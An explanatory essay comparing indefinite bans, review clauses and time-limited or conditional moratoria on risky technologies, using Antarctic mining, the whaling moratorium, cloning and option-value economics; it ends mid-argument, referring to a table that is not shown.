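# Permanent bans and revisable moratoria as forms of technological restraint

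## What forms can a ban or a pause take?

A government that considers a technology dangerous can prohibit it with no end date, as Germany did with human cloning, suspend work on it for a set number of years, or suspend work until more is known about the risks. People usually call the open-ended prohibition a ban and either kind of suspension a moratorium. Lawmakers, scientists and diplomats have argued over which to choose in cases including cloned embryos, deep-sea mining and ocean fertilization. The choice affects how well a restraint survives its opponents, how much it leaves later generations to decide, and whether a society is more likely to release a technology too early or to forbid it long after the reason has gone.

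### Why the names mislead

A permanent law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and legislatures repeal laws fairly often. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a study of American laws with expiry dates, mentions two bankruptcy acts that lasted for periods that had little to do with whether they were written to expire. Congress wrote the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 to last five years but repealed it after three. The act of 1841 had no end date, and Congress repealed it in 1843.

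"Moratorium" is used just as loosely. The word comes from the law of debt, where it meant a deferral of payment. In international law, according to *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025), a moratorium may run for a fixed period or indefinitely, and it may or may not bind the states that agree to it. The President's Council on Bioethics used the terms more narrowly when it advised the US government on cloning. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a "ban" was indefinite and a "moratorium" had a time limit. Readers who apply that distinction to treaties will sometimes misread them, so it is safer to define a moratorium broadly, as any suspension that its makers present as temporary, with or without an end date.

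The dispute over seabed mining shows that labels don't always distinguish one form of restraint from another. Singh and colleagues counted 25 states that had called for a "precautionary pause" in international waters by August 2024, six that had called for a "moratorium" and one, France, that had called for a "ban". WFW, a law firm that acts for mining contractors, describes the "pause" as a conditional moratorium, which would last until regulators had finished certain rules or until mining could go ahead without risking significant harm. RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam, quotes Pradeep Singh as saying of the choice between "pause" and "moratorium" that "the effect is more important than the label or terminology."

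### Five features to look for

The effect depends above all on the default, meaning what happens to the restraint if nobody can agree to act. Gersen writes that permanent and temporary laws "differ only in their respective default rules", since a legislature can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default matters because someone has to draft a bill, find time for it and assemble a majority, and many laws stay as they are because nobody manages it. When Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994, it included a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature re-enacts it. Ten years later, some members' proposals to make the ban permanent did not pass, and it lapsed without anyone having to win a vote against it.

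A sunset clause ends a ban or pause at a stated time, while a review clause requires or permits reconsideration at a stated time but leaves the restraint in force. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding by arguing that it would force legislators to debate the army again and vote in front of their constituents. Gersen is less confident, because legislators may examine a renewal less closely than they did the original law.

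Lifting criteria are the conditions for ending a restraint. An indefinite ban may have none. Some of the criteria proposed for the seabed are fairly concrete, such as the completion of mining regulations, while others require a comprehensive understanding of the environmental, social and economic risks. In either case, someone must have the authority to decide that the criteria have been met. If nobody has that authority, or those who have it cannot agree, a suspension "until the science is adequate" may last as long as any ban.

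It also matters who may reopen the question, and by what majority. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that a law on import duties should have an end date, because otherwise the president or a single house could block its repeal. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* makes much the same case for laws that give powers to the president, since with a sunset provision those powers end unless Congress renews them. Drafters can also entrench a rule, making it harder to repeal than an ordinary one, though whether one generation may do this to the next is a moral question as well as a technical one.

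Finally, a treaty may let one party withdraw from the restraint without the others' consent. Some members of the International Whaling Commission opted out of its moratorium on commercial whaling this way. Such a restraint can remain formally in force while the states with the strongest interest in the activity continue it.

These features yield four basic forms.

| Form | If nobody acts | What brings the question back | Example |
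|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | The restraint continues | A proposal to repeal it | Germany's Embryo Protection Act (1990) |
| Ban with a review clause | The restraint continues | A stated date or interval for reconsideration | Resolution on ocean fertilization under the London Convention and Protocol (2008) |
| Conditional moratorium | The restraint continues until the conditions hold | Evidence that the conditions hold | Decision on ocean fertilization under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2008) |
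| Time-limited moratorium | The restraint ends on the stated date | The approach of that date | Ten-year halt to oil and gas drilling along part of the US–Mexico seabed boundary (treaty of 2000) |

The two middle rows concern ocean fertilization in the same year. Ocean fertilization means adding nutrients to seawater so that more plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. As Singh and colleagues recount, the parties to the biodiversity convention asked governments to ensure that it did not take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The parties to the London agreements, which govern dumping at sea, agreed that states should allow only legitimate scientific research, and that they would review the resolution at appropriate intervals as knowledge improved. Good evidence would satisfy the condition in the biodiversity decision, but the parties to the London agreements would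 still have to agree to change their resolution.

Real agreements often mix these forms. Ten parties, including Russia, China, the United States and the European Union, have agreed not to fish commercially in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years from 2021. After that, the moratorium extends automatically by five years at a time unless any one party objects. It therefore combines a time limit with a restraint that continues by default.

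### Thirty states and a three-quarters rule

A hypothetical example shows how much the default can matter. Thirty states have agreed to hold back a technology, and they make decisions about it by a three-quarters majority. A decision therefore needs 23 votes, and any 8 states can block it.

Suppose that 30 states are bound by a restraint, and that ending or renewing it takes 23 votes. If the restraint continues by default, 8 states that want to keep it can do so indefinitely, even if the other 22 want to end it. If it lapses every ten years unless the states renew it, 8 states that want to end it can do so when it next comes up for renewal, even if the other 22 want to keep it.

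If all 30 states vote, a restraint that continues by default survives with at least 8 supporters, while one that lapses by default needs at least 23. With 8 to 22 supporters, the default therefore determines the outcome. That range depends on the majority required. If 16 votes were enough for any decision, the default would determine the outcome only in a 15–15 tie. If decisions had to be unanimous, it would do so with anywhere from 1 to 29 supporters.

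In March 2026, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) failed to renew a moratorium that required unanimous consent, although it concerned trade rather than dangerous technology. Since 1998, they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. They treated the moratorium as temporary and renewed it 11 times in 27 years, typically for two years at a time, according to Ambey's *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (2026). Renewal required consensus among all 166 members. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 of them agreed to an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. USTR, the American trade office, wanted the extension, but nobody disputes that the moratorium expired because consensus failed.

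The United States had proposed in November 2025 to make the moratorium permanent. If the members had agreed, ending it would also have required consensus, so Brazil and Turkey would have had to persuade 164 others. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 60 members had turned to a separate agreement that bans the duties permanently. The wider moratorium was still lapsed in early October (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

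When a moratorium lapses, actors regain the freedom to do what it barred, but they may not use it. Ambey saw little sign in July that governments were rushing to impose duties. Tariffs leave time to watch and respond, but with some technologies a single actor who uses the freedom may do the damage.

The vote also depends on what would replace the restraint. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, which models renewal votes in a legislature, concludes that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. If the same holds for the thirty states, a lukewarm government may well vote to renew the restraint if the alternative is no control, and let it lapse if workable regulation is ready to take its place.

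### Ending too early, ending too late

A restraint can fail by ending before anyone understands the danger or can manage it (premature release), or by continuing after its justification has gone (ossified prohibition). The President's Council on Bioethics recognized both risks when it wrote that a ban on cloning, or a refusal to enact one, might "later look undesirable and yet difficult to undo".

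Guarding against premature release tends to make an ossified prohibition more likely, and vice versa. Suppose 12 of the thirty states still want the restraint and 18 want it gone. If the restraint continues by default, it stays in place. This prevents a premature release if the 12 are right about the danger but produces an ossified prohibition if the 18 are right, and nobody can be certain at the time which group is right. A higher majority for repeal, a longer time limit or stricter lifting criteria will have the same double effect, because each makes the restraint harder to end whether or not the reasons for it still hold.

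Gersen's rule of thumb is that temporary laws have the advantage where the first judgment is likely to be wrong, and permanent laws where it is likely to be right. The rule is sensible but leaves out how much harm each mistake would do. A government that thinks a technology is probably harmless might still prefer a permanent ban if it could not undo the technology's release.

Lowering the voting threshold does not solve the problem either. With a simple majority, the default hardly matters, but whether the restraint continues can then depend on one or two governments changing their minds after an election. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, and how much evidence is available depends on what the restraint forbids.

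### Research, development and use

A government can forbid people to study a technology, to build and test working versions of it, or to use it. The effect of a ban or moratorium depends on which of these activities it covers. If a ten-year moratorium covers only use, research can continue, and the people who decide whether to renew it will know more than those who imposed it. If it also covers research, they may have to decide on much the same evidence as those who imposed it.

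All 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics wanted an indefinite ban on cloning to produce children. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research, which would lapse if Congress took no further action, and the other seven wanted the research to proceed under regulation. The majority expected animal studies to provide evidence within four years and thought researchers might also find alternatives that did not require cloned embryos. The minority replied that only the research itself could resolve the uncertainty about its value.

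The majority also hoped that a moratorium would give scientists a reason to help write proper rules. But the moratorium would have ended after four years even if no rules had been written, which weakened that incentive. Congress had already failed, in 1998 and again in 2001–2002, to pass a ban on cloning children that nearly everyone supported. Scientists who expected another deadlock could have waited for the moratorium to end and then gone ahead without rules.

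The stages can be hard to separate. Cloning for reproduction and cloning for medical research both begin with creating a cloned embryo, so a ban on creating one stops both. A ban only on implanting the embryo leaves researchers free to improve the technique, and the President's Council on Bioethics warned that doctor–patient confidentiality would make violations almost impossible to detect. An indefinite ban on use may therefore be weaker than a temporary ban that also covers earlier stages.

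A government that permits development while it suspends use should also expect well-funded opposition from investors when the suspension comes up for renewal. Seabed contractors, for example, have spent heavily on exploration and have tested mining methods while commercial extraction is on hold until there are rules. The law firm WFW argues that even a temporary refusal to consider their applications would probably breach their rights and could amount to expropriation. But WFW has clients to defend, and researchers cited by RIFS see a clear legal basis for a deferral.

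Bans and pauses also differ in whether the technology is already in use. Singh and colleagues distinguish moratoria that preserve the status quo from those that reverse it. The Arctic agreement preserved it in waters where nobody had ever fished commercially, while the whaling moratorium reversed a practice more than a century old. An early halt affects fewer livelihoods and investments, but the people who impose it usually have less evidence about the danger.

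## What do the Antarctic mining ban and the whaling moratorium show about review dates?

The ban on mining in Antarctica and the moratorium on commercial whaling both continue unless governments agree to end them, but each came with a review date. Starting in 2048, governments may hold a conference to review the Antarctic ban, which many people wrongly believe will expire then. The International Whaling Commission committed to reconsidering its moratorium by 1990, and the moratorium remained in force long after that date.

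### A minerals convention that no state ratified

The governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 thought it too early to deal with mining. According to the introductory note to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the subject came up again in 1970, after companies had asked about prospecting in the seas around the continent. The consultative parties, the states that make decisions under the treaty, asked scientists for advice. The scientists thought the risks were great, but not great enough to rule out mining from the start. In 1977 the parties urged their own nationals and other states not to explore for minerals or extract them while governments worked towards an agreed set of rules. The moratorium was therefore conditional on a legal agreement rather than a scientific finding.

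The parties finished those rules in June 1988, after six years of negotiation. Under the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA), no mining activity could go ahead until decision-makers had enough information to judge its effects. They would have had to conclude that it would not significantly harm air and water quality, wildlife populations or the climate, among other things. They would also have had to confirm that safe technology existed and that someone could monitor the environment and respond to accidents. A new commission and several regulatory committees would have run the system. CRAMRA was in effect a detailed set of lifting criteria, with institutions to apply them.

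CRAMRA, which set the conditions under which mining might begin in Antarctica, could enter into force only if every state with a territorial claim there joined, so a single claimant could stop it. Australia did so in May 1989, when its prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that it would not sign and would seek a complete ban on mining instead. As the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* recounts, the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative that August. Environmental groups had by then campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica", according to MercoPress (2016). No state ever ratified CRAMRA.

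The parties then negotiated the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, in just under a year. It entered into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, and has no end date.

The exception for research leaves room for argument, because geologists and prospectors sometimes use almost identical methods. When the parties discussed this before CRAMRA, they distinguished research from prospecting on the grounds that scientists had to notify other states of their work in advance and make their observations freely available.

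### How the Antarctic ban could end

Article 25 of the Protocol contains two procedures for changing the ban. Under the first, the consultative parties may amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree. This procedure will still be available after 2048, so it is slightly misleading to describe unanimity as the rule "until 2048", as people often do.

The second procedure opens in January 2048, 50 years after the Protocol entered into force. Any one consultative party may then request a conference to review how the Protocol is working, and the parties must hold it as soon as practicable. If nobody asks, there will be no conference. If a conference does meet, the text of *Article 25* requires three things before the ban can end:

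1. The conference must adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties to the Protocol. The majority must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
2. The amendment must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way of deciding whether an activity is acceptable and on what conditions. The regime must also safeguard the interests of the states that claim territory in Antarctica and of those that do not recognize the claims.
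3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify the amendment, including every one of the 26.

The last requirement gives each of the original 26 a veto. Daily Maverick's *Helsinki Explained*, a report from the 2023 treaty meeting, puts the number of decision-making states at 29. Three-quarters of 29 rounds up to 22, so an amendment ratified by all 26 will already have enough ratifications. Only the three states that became consultative parties after 1991 lose a veto in 2048. They can block an amendment under the unanimity procedure, but not one that comes out of a review conference.

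The requirement for a mining regime means that governments would have to negotiate something much like CRAMRA again. This lifting criterion is unusual because it depends on agreement rather than evidence. Even proof that mining was safe would not end the ban without an agreed regime, while governments could end it without such proof if all 26 accepted a regime with weak standards.

A withdrawal clause makes the vetoes less secure than they look. If a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban and the amendment has not entered into force three years later, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. Its departure takes effect two years after that. Suppose a conference adopts an amendment in 2050 with the support of 20 of the original 26, and one of the other six refuses to ratify it. The amendment would not enter into force, but any party could give notice from 2053 and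 be free of the ban as early as 2055, so mining might still go ahead.

Governments that want to keep the ban secure therefore need to block any amendment at the conference itself. That takes 7 of the original 26, or enough of all the parties to deny the amendment a majority. A state that wants to mine must persuade a conference to adopt an amendment that includes a mining regime before it can withdraw, because demanding a review is not enough.

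Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings, in a 2022 analysis for the German research institute GIGA, think it is difficult to assess how likely a withdrawal is. They point out that a state that left could notionally mine without any legal constraint under the Antarctic treaties, and that the whole treaty system might collapse as a result. Short accounts of Article 25 tend to omit the possibility of withdrawal. *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), an explainer by the campaigning coalition ASOC, covers the amendment procedure in five steps but does not mention the special right to withdraw when an amendment stalls. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, refers to a mining regime "agreed to by consensus", although a conference could adopt one over the objections of six of the original 26.

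### The price of American consent

The United States wanted the review and the right to withdraw. Congress had called in 1990 for an indefinite ban, but George H.W. Bush's administration resisted. According to a senator's floor statement on Vote Smart's website, the US delegates went to Madrid in the spring of 1991 with instructions to seek a ban that would lift after perhaps 20 or 30 years. The senator was attacking Bush's record, so this account may be slanted.

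The chief US delegate, Curtis Bohlen, was open about not wanting a permanent ban. After the spring meeting, he said that the ban would last at least 50 years but that future generations could change it (*Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1991). In June the United States held up the signing, although the other 25 voting members were ready. On 3 July, President Bush announced that his government would sign, saying that the new terms for lifting or amending the ban protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (statement, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library website, 1991).

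Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024) quotes a blunter description of the bargain from a 1992 committee of the House of Representatives. The committee said the United States had been willing to accept an "indefinite" ban but not a "permanent" one, in case it later needed the minerals, and had made the withdrawal clause a condition of signing. The committee evidently understood a permanent ban as one that a country could not leave.

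The Protocol could not enter into force until all 26 consultative parties had ratified it, so the United States could have blocked it as Australia had blocked CRAMRA. The review conference and the right to withdraw helped to secure the American signature, but they may not have been necessary. The other 25 governments were ready to sign and Congress favoured a ban, so Bush might eventually have accepted stricter terms.

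### Why people think the ban expires in 2048

News reports were already making this mistake in 1991, when governments signed the Protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991), a Reuters report on the October signing, described a ban on mining "for the next 50 years". Four months earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* had called the proposal a 55-year ban. Both treated the first date on which a review could lead to change as the date on which the ban would end. One reason is that "50-year ban" is much easier to fit into a news story than an explanation of Article 25. ASOC suggests another, that people understandably fear greed will win if it gets the chance.

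Nothing will happen automatically in 2048. The ban will continue if no state requests a conference, or if a conference meets and cannot agree. Even if a conference adopts an amendment, the ban will bind every state that remains in the Protocol until the amendment enters into force.

The consultative parties have tried at least twice to correct the belief that the Protocol expires in 2048. In 2016 they passed a resolution noting that it does not and declaring their firm commitment to "retain and continue to implement" the mining ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). In 2023 another resolution, in the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's *Final Report* (2023), asked governments to commit to "dispelling the myth" that the treaty or the Protocol expires in 2048 or at any other time. A US embassy official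 told Daily Maverick that all the consultative parties, which include Russia and China, supported the 2023 resolution.

Neither resolution changed Article 25, and neither is binding. They may still have some political value, since a government that calls for mining in 2048 will have to explain why it reaffirmed the ban in 2023. In the second resolution, the parties correct the belief that the ban expires, but they make a smaller error by describing Article 25 as relating "solely to the possibility of a review conference". The article also allows unanimous amendment at any time and, in some circumstances, withdrawal. Although the ban does not expire, it may become less secure after 2048.

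Flamm and Hemmings argue that the prospect of a review is already affecting what governments do. They call it a "twinkling green light" for future mining, and they want the consultative parties to make a binding promise now never to extract Antarctic oil and gas. They are partly concerned about Russia. According to Daily Maverick, a Russian state survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, has been mapping oil and gas in the Southern Ocean. The ship uses a South African port, and both countries defend its work as scientific research. CSIS reports that a Russian firm announced in 2020 that it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential hydrocarbons.

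These surveys are good evidence that Russia is interested in what lies under the Southern Ocean, but weaker evidence that the review date caused that interest. A government might want to know the size of a deposit even if the ban had no review provision, because it expected other states to break the rules one day or because the information would strengthen its position in territorial disputes.

The ban's survival since 1998 is not strong evidence for its design either. CSIS cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that Antarctic oil would be worth extracting only at more than $200 a barrel, while the highest price on record was about $150. No government has yet had much to gain from mining in Antarctica, so the ban has not faced serious commercial pressure.

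### A whaling review due by 1990

The whaling moratorium has faced such pressure from the beginning because it closed down an existing industry. The International Whaling Commission works under a 1946 convention, which the Dutch government publishes as *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). In its preamble, the founding governments said they wanted to conserve whale stocks "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The members set catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. To change it, they need three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

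In 1982 the International Whaling Commission added paragraph 10(e), the moratorium on commercial whaling, to the Schedule by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

The whaling moratorium is a paragraph in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, though the paragraph does not contain the word "moratorium". It sets commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, and continuing "thereafter". It also commits the members to keep the provision under review, using the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, they were to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider changing it and setting other catch limits.

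Paragraph 10(e) therefore contains a review clause rather than a sunset clause. The members had to consider new limits but were free to adopt none. They had not specified how many whales would be enough or what the assessment would have to show. A government could take part in the review, accept all the scientific findings and still vote to keep the limits at zero without breaking its commitment.

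The 1990 deadline passed with the zero limits in place. Scientists continued to work on a safer way of managing whaling, and in 1994 the Commission accepted their Revised Management Procedure, which calculates catch limits from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. The procedure sets lower limits when the estimates are less certain. But the members would not use it until they had agreed on a scheme for inspecting and observing whaling, and they never did. As with CRAMRA, governments had worked out how an activity might safely take place but had not agreed to allow it.

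The zero limits took very little effort to maintain. In its *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998), for example, the International Whaling Commission simply replaced the dates in the relevant paragraphs and tables with those of the next seasons, because members had not modified the limits at that year's meeting.

In 2006, supporters of whaling won a vote of 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration did not change the Schedule. Changing it would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast, 16 more than they had. In 2010 the members tried to negotiate a compromise that would have permitted some commercial catches under the Commission's control, but the talks failed.

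In 2018 the members of the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to set catch limits for certain species, according to the Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention For The Regulation*. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. At the same meeting, a majority supported a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, but the proposal fell short of the required three-quarters. After both votes, the moratorium's zero catch limits still applied, including in the proposed sanctuary, and the members bound by the moratorium still could not hunt whales commercially. The members did agree on limits for subsistence whaling by aboriginal communities, which suggests that they could reach decisions when they did not disagree about the purpose. Japan withdrew from the convention, and so from the Commission, in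 2019.

The moratorium never stopped all whaling. Some members opted out from the start, and those that accepted it could still kill whales for what they described as scientific purposes, as a California Coastal Commission staff report (2010) noted. These exceptions reduced the pressure on some governments to win a vote and made it harder to tell how zero commercial catches would have affected whales.

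### A temporary measure or a change of purpose?

Governments that support whaling see the moratorium as a temporary conservation measure whose scientific purpose has been met. They can cite the convention's preamble, in which conservation is a means of keeping the industry going, and paragraph 10(e), which refers to "the establishment of other catch limits". By 1994 scientists had provided a method for setting those limits. In their view, the inspection scheme then became a pretext for keeping the moratorium, because a government that opposed all commercial whaling had no reason to help design a scheme that would allow it to resume.

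There were also good reasons to insist on inspection. A cautious catch limit protects whales only if whalers observe it, so even a government willing to see whaling resume might refuse until it could check compliance. But this justifies a delay only while the members are seriously trying to agree on an inspection scheme. After a decade or more without agreement, it becomes hard to tell a government that wants better inspection from one that does not want whaling.

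Opponents of whaling can reply that they need no pretext. The convention lets its members set catch limits, and paragraph 10(e) does not require them to set a limit above zero. Many people came to believe that killing whales for profit was wrong, however many whales there were. If their governments voted accordingly, they were using the convention's procedures, and there is no obvious reason why they should have to follow the priorities of 1946.

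This is a good argument for each government's right to change its mind, but a less convincing account of what the members decided together. They needed three-quarters of the votes to impose the moratorium but only slightly more than a quarter to keep it, so its survival does not show that most of them had adopted a new purpose. In 2006 a majority of one supported the opposite position, although by 2018 a clear majority opposed new catch limits. The 2006 vote means that opponents of whaling cannot treat the continued zero limits as proof of a collective decision. It does not settle the matter in favour of whaling, since members may reasonably want broad agreement before they reopen an industry that had depleted so many stocks.

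Whether the whaling moratorium stayed in place after the reason for it had gone depends on which reason one accepts. If the reason was that nobody knew how to set a safe limit, it had largely gone by 1994 for stocks with good population estimates. If the reason was that whalers could not be trusted without supervision, it remained as long as there was no inspection scheme. If the reason is that commercial whaling is wrong in itself, no scientific review could remove it. The members' promise in 1982 to act on scientific advice fits the first two reasons better than the third. But they did not write down what would count as success, so each government could apply its own test.

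### What the review dates achieved

The two restraints have the same default but differ in most other respects.

| Feature | Antarctic mining ban | Whaling moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The ban continues | Zero catch limits continue |
| Review | A conference from 2048, if one consultative party requests it | Continuing review, with an assessment due by 1990 |
| Votes needed to end it | All consultative parties; or, from 2048, adoption by a conference and ratification by all of the original 26 | Three-quarters of the votes cast |
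| Lifting criteria | A binding legal regime for mining | None stated |
| Exit | Withdrawal if an adopted amendment stalls for three years | Opting out by objecting to the measure, or leaving the convention |

Only the whaling case offers evidence of what happens when a review falls due, because the earliest date for an Antarctic conference is more than two decades away. The 1990 date gave scientists a task and a deadline, and their work led to a usable method four years after it was due. The deadline did not produce a decision on whether to resume whaling. Governments that wanted zero catches lost nothing by letting the discussion continue, and the members had not agreed on any result that would oblige them to vote differently.

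The Antarctic review date had its main effect before the Protocol was signed, when it made the ban acceptable to the United States. Because the date was 50 years away, supporters of a ban gave up very little at the time by agreeing to it. It has since caused much confusion, and the consultative parties have had to spend effort denying that the ban will expire. A review provision without such a prominent date might have caused less trouble, but it might also have reassured the Americans less.

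The rules on opting out may matter more than the review dates. The Protocol does not permit reservations, so no state could join it and exempt itself from the mining ban. A member of the Whaling Commission could opt out of the moratorium without leaving, so some of the governments with the strongest interest in whaling were never bound by the rule the others were reviewing.

The Protocol also makes it risky to block an amendment once a conference has adopted it. If a government refuses to ratify the amendment, other states may withdraw and mine without any common rules. States that want to mine may one day be able to threaten this credibly, but the whaling case is a reason to doubt that the threat would produce a compromise. Members of the whaling convention can withdraw without waiting for an amendment to stall, yet the opponents of whaling did not give way. Japan left, and the zero catch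 limits stayed in place for the members still bound by them.

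## When is waiting worth more than deciding now?

Governments that blocked mining in Antarctica gave up any income from the minerals but kept the chance to decide later, when they might know more. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value that chance. Their reasoning supports pausing a dangerous technology rather than releasing it immediately or banning it permanently, but it depends on the pause lasting until the evidence arrives. If that is doubtful, an indefinite ban may be the better choice, and in some cases immediate release is.

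### The value of keeping a choice open

Cost–benefit analysis, the usual way of comparing public projects, typically replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and picks the option with the highest total. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) show that this method can lead to the wrong choice when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who rely on averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Economists call this case for delay the irreversibility effect.

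The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost–benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose preservation is worth 320 if it contains valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Waiting for one period and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits to find out will keep the forest if it contains the information and clear it if not. A government that clears the forest immediately cannot restore it, and one that commits itself to preservation may be left with a forest worth 60. The quasi-option value is the value of what one can learn by putting off the irreversible decision, so delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

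In Arrow and Fisher's view, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but the action can still be right if the reduced benefits exceed its costs. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this correction as a shadow tax. An official who ignores the possibility of learning can still reach the right decision by subtracting the quasi-option value from the value of acting now.

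### A technology that is probably safe

A hypothetical technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and nobody can undo its release. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, it yields no benefit and causes a one-time harm of 100. After the first period, everyone will know whether it is dangerous, even if nobody has released it.

Releasing the technology now brings a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100, which is worth 18 − 10 = 8 on average. Never releasing it is worth 0. A government that waits one period will release the technology only if it is safe, which gives it a 90% chance of gaining 10 from one period of benefits. Waiting is therefore worth 9 on average, making it the best choice.

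In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes three approaches to such a decision, which differ in whether the government can postpone its choice and whether it expects to learn anything. With these numbers, the three approaches give the following values.

| What the government can do | Release now | Hold back in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Release now or never | 8 | 0 |
| Release later, without learning anything | 8 | 0 |
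| Release later, after learning the truth | 8 | 9 |

The middle row contains a 0 because a government that had learned nothing by the second period would continue to hold the technology back. Releasing it then without knowing whether it is safe would be worth 9 − 10 = −1.

The quasi-option value is how much learning is worth to a government that has already decided to hold back, which is 9 − 0 = 9. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, defined a different option value. It is the best the government can do if it can wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must decide now or never, which is 9 − 8 = 1.

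Both figures lead to the right decision. Subtracting a shadow tax of 9 from the value of immediate release leaves −1, which is worse than the 0 from holding back without learning. The Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, which also favors waiting. Traeger adds that the quasi-option value is not always enough by itself. If the technology would be worth releasing later even without new information, the government must also count the value of that opportunity, which is zero in this example.

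The figures can't be used interchangeably to measure how much a pause is worth. Suppose that enforcing the pause costs 2. An official who mistook the quasi-option value of 9 for the gain from waiting would still favor the pause, but it would now be worth 7, less than the 8 from immediate release. This mistake is easier to make because "quasi-option value" has more than one definition. The OECD uses the term for the value of the pause minus the value of the better immediate decision, which here is 1.

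Waiting is slightly better in this example because it gives up one period of expected benefits, worth 9, to avoid an expected harm of 10. If the harm were 50 instead of 100, waiting would avoid an expected harm of only 5, and the government should release the technology immediately. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for firms: they should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

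Impatience can also make deciding now the better choice. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the return is worth 1.5 before discounting, because the investor has a one-half chance of gaining 3 and otherwise doesn't invest. Waiting is therefore better only if the investor values a gain in the next period at more than two-thirds of the same gain today.

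The pause also has to be likely to reveal whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose the government will keep holding back the hypothetical technology if its danger is still unknown after one period. Waiting then beats immediate release only if the chance of learning the truth in that period is more than 8 in 9. Few research programmes could offer such a high chance, and a moratorium that stops the relevant research lowers it further. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn about the danger only by developing the technology.

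Economists have made few estimates of these values for real decisions. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that the quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Fisher and Hanemann agree with one of their critics that nobody can estimate a quasi-option value separately and then add it to an analysis. It comes out of an analysis that already accounts for the prospects for learning. The theory is therefore more useful for finding which assumptions a decision depends on than for calculating the exact value of a pause.

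### If the pause lapses or the ban sticks

So far we have assumed that the government will keep the pause going until it knows the truth, and then act on what it has learned. A real government may let a pause lapse before then, or keep a ban in place after the evidence no longer supports it.

Let λ be the chance that the pause lapses before anyone learns whether the technology is safe, and suppose that someone then releases it at once. If the pause holds, it is worth 9, as before. If it lapses, the technology comes into use in the second period whether or not it is safe, and the pause is worth −1. Its expected value is therefore 9 − 10λ. In general, if p is the probability of danger, b the benefit per period and H the harm, the pause is worth (1 − p)b − λpH.

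Let r be the chance that the government lifts a ban once the technology has proved safe. Suppose for now that the ban never ends before then. The technology then causes no harm, and it yields benefits in the second period only if it is safe and the government lifts the ban. The ban is therefore worth r(1 − p)b, or 9r in the example.

The ban is better than the pause when

λpH > (1 − r)(1 − p)b.

The left side is the expected harm from a premature release under the pause. The right side is the expected benefit society loses from a ban that has become too rigid to revise. With p = 0.1 and b = 10, the ban is better if the chance of a lapse exceeds the figure in this table.

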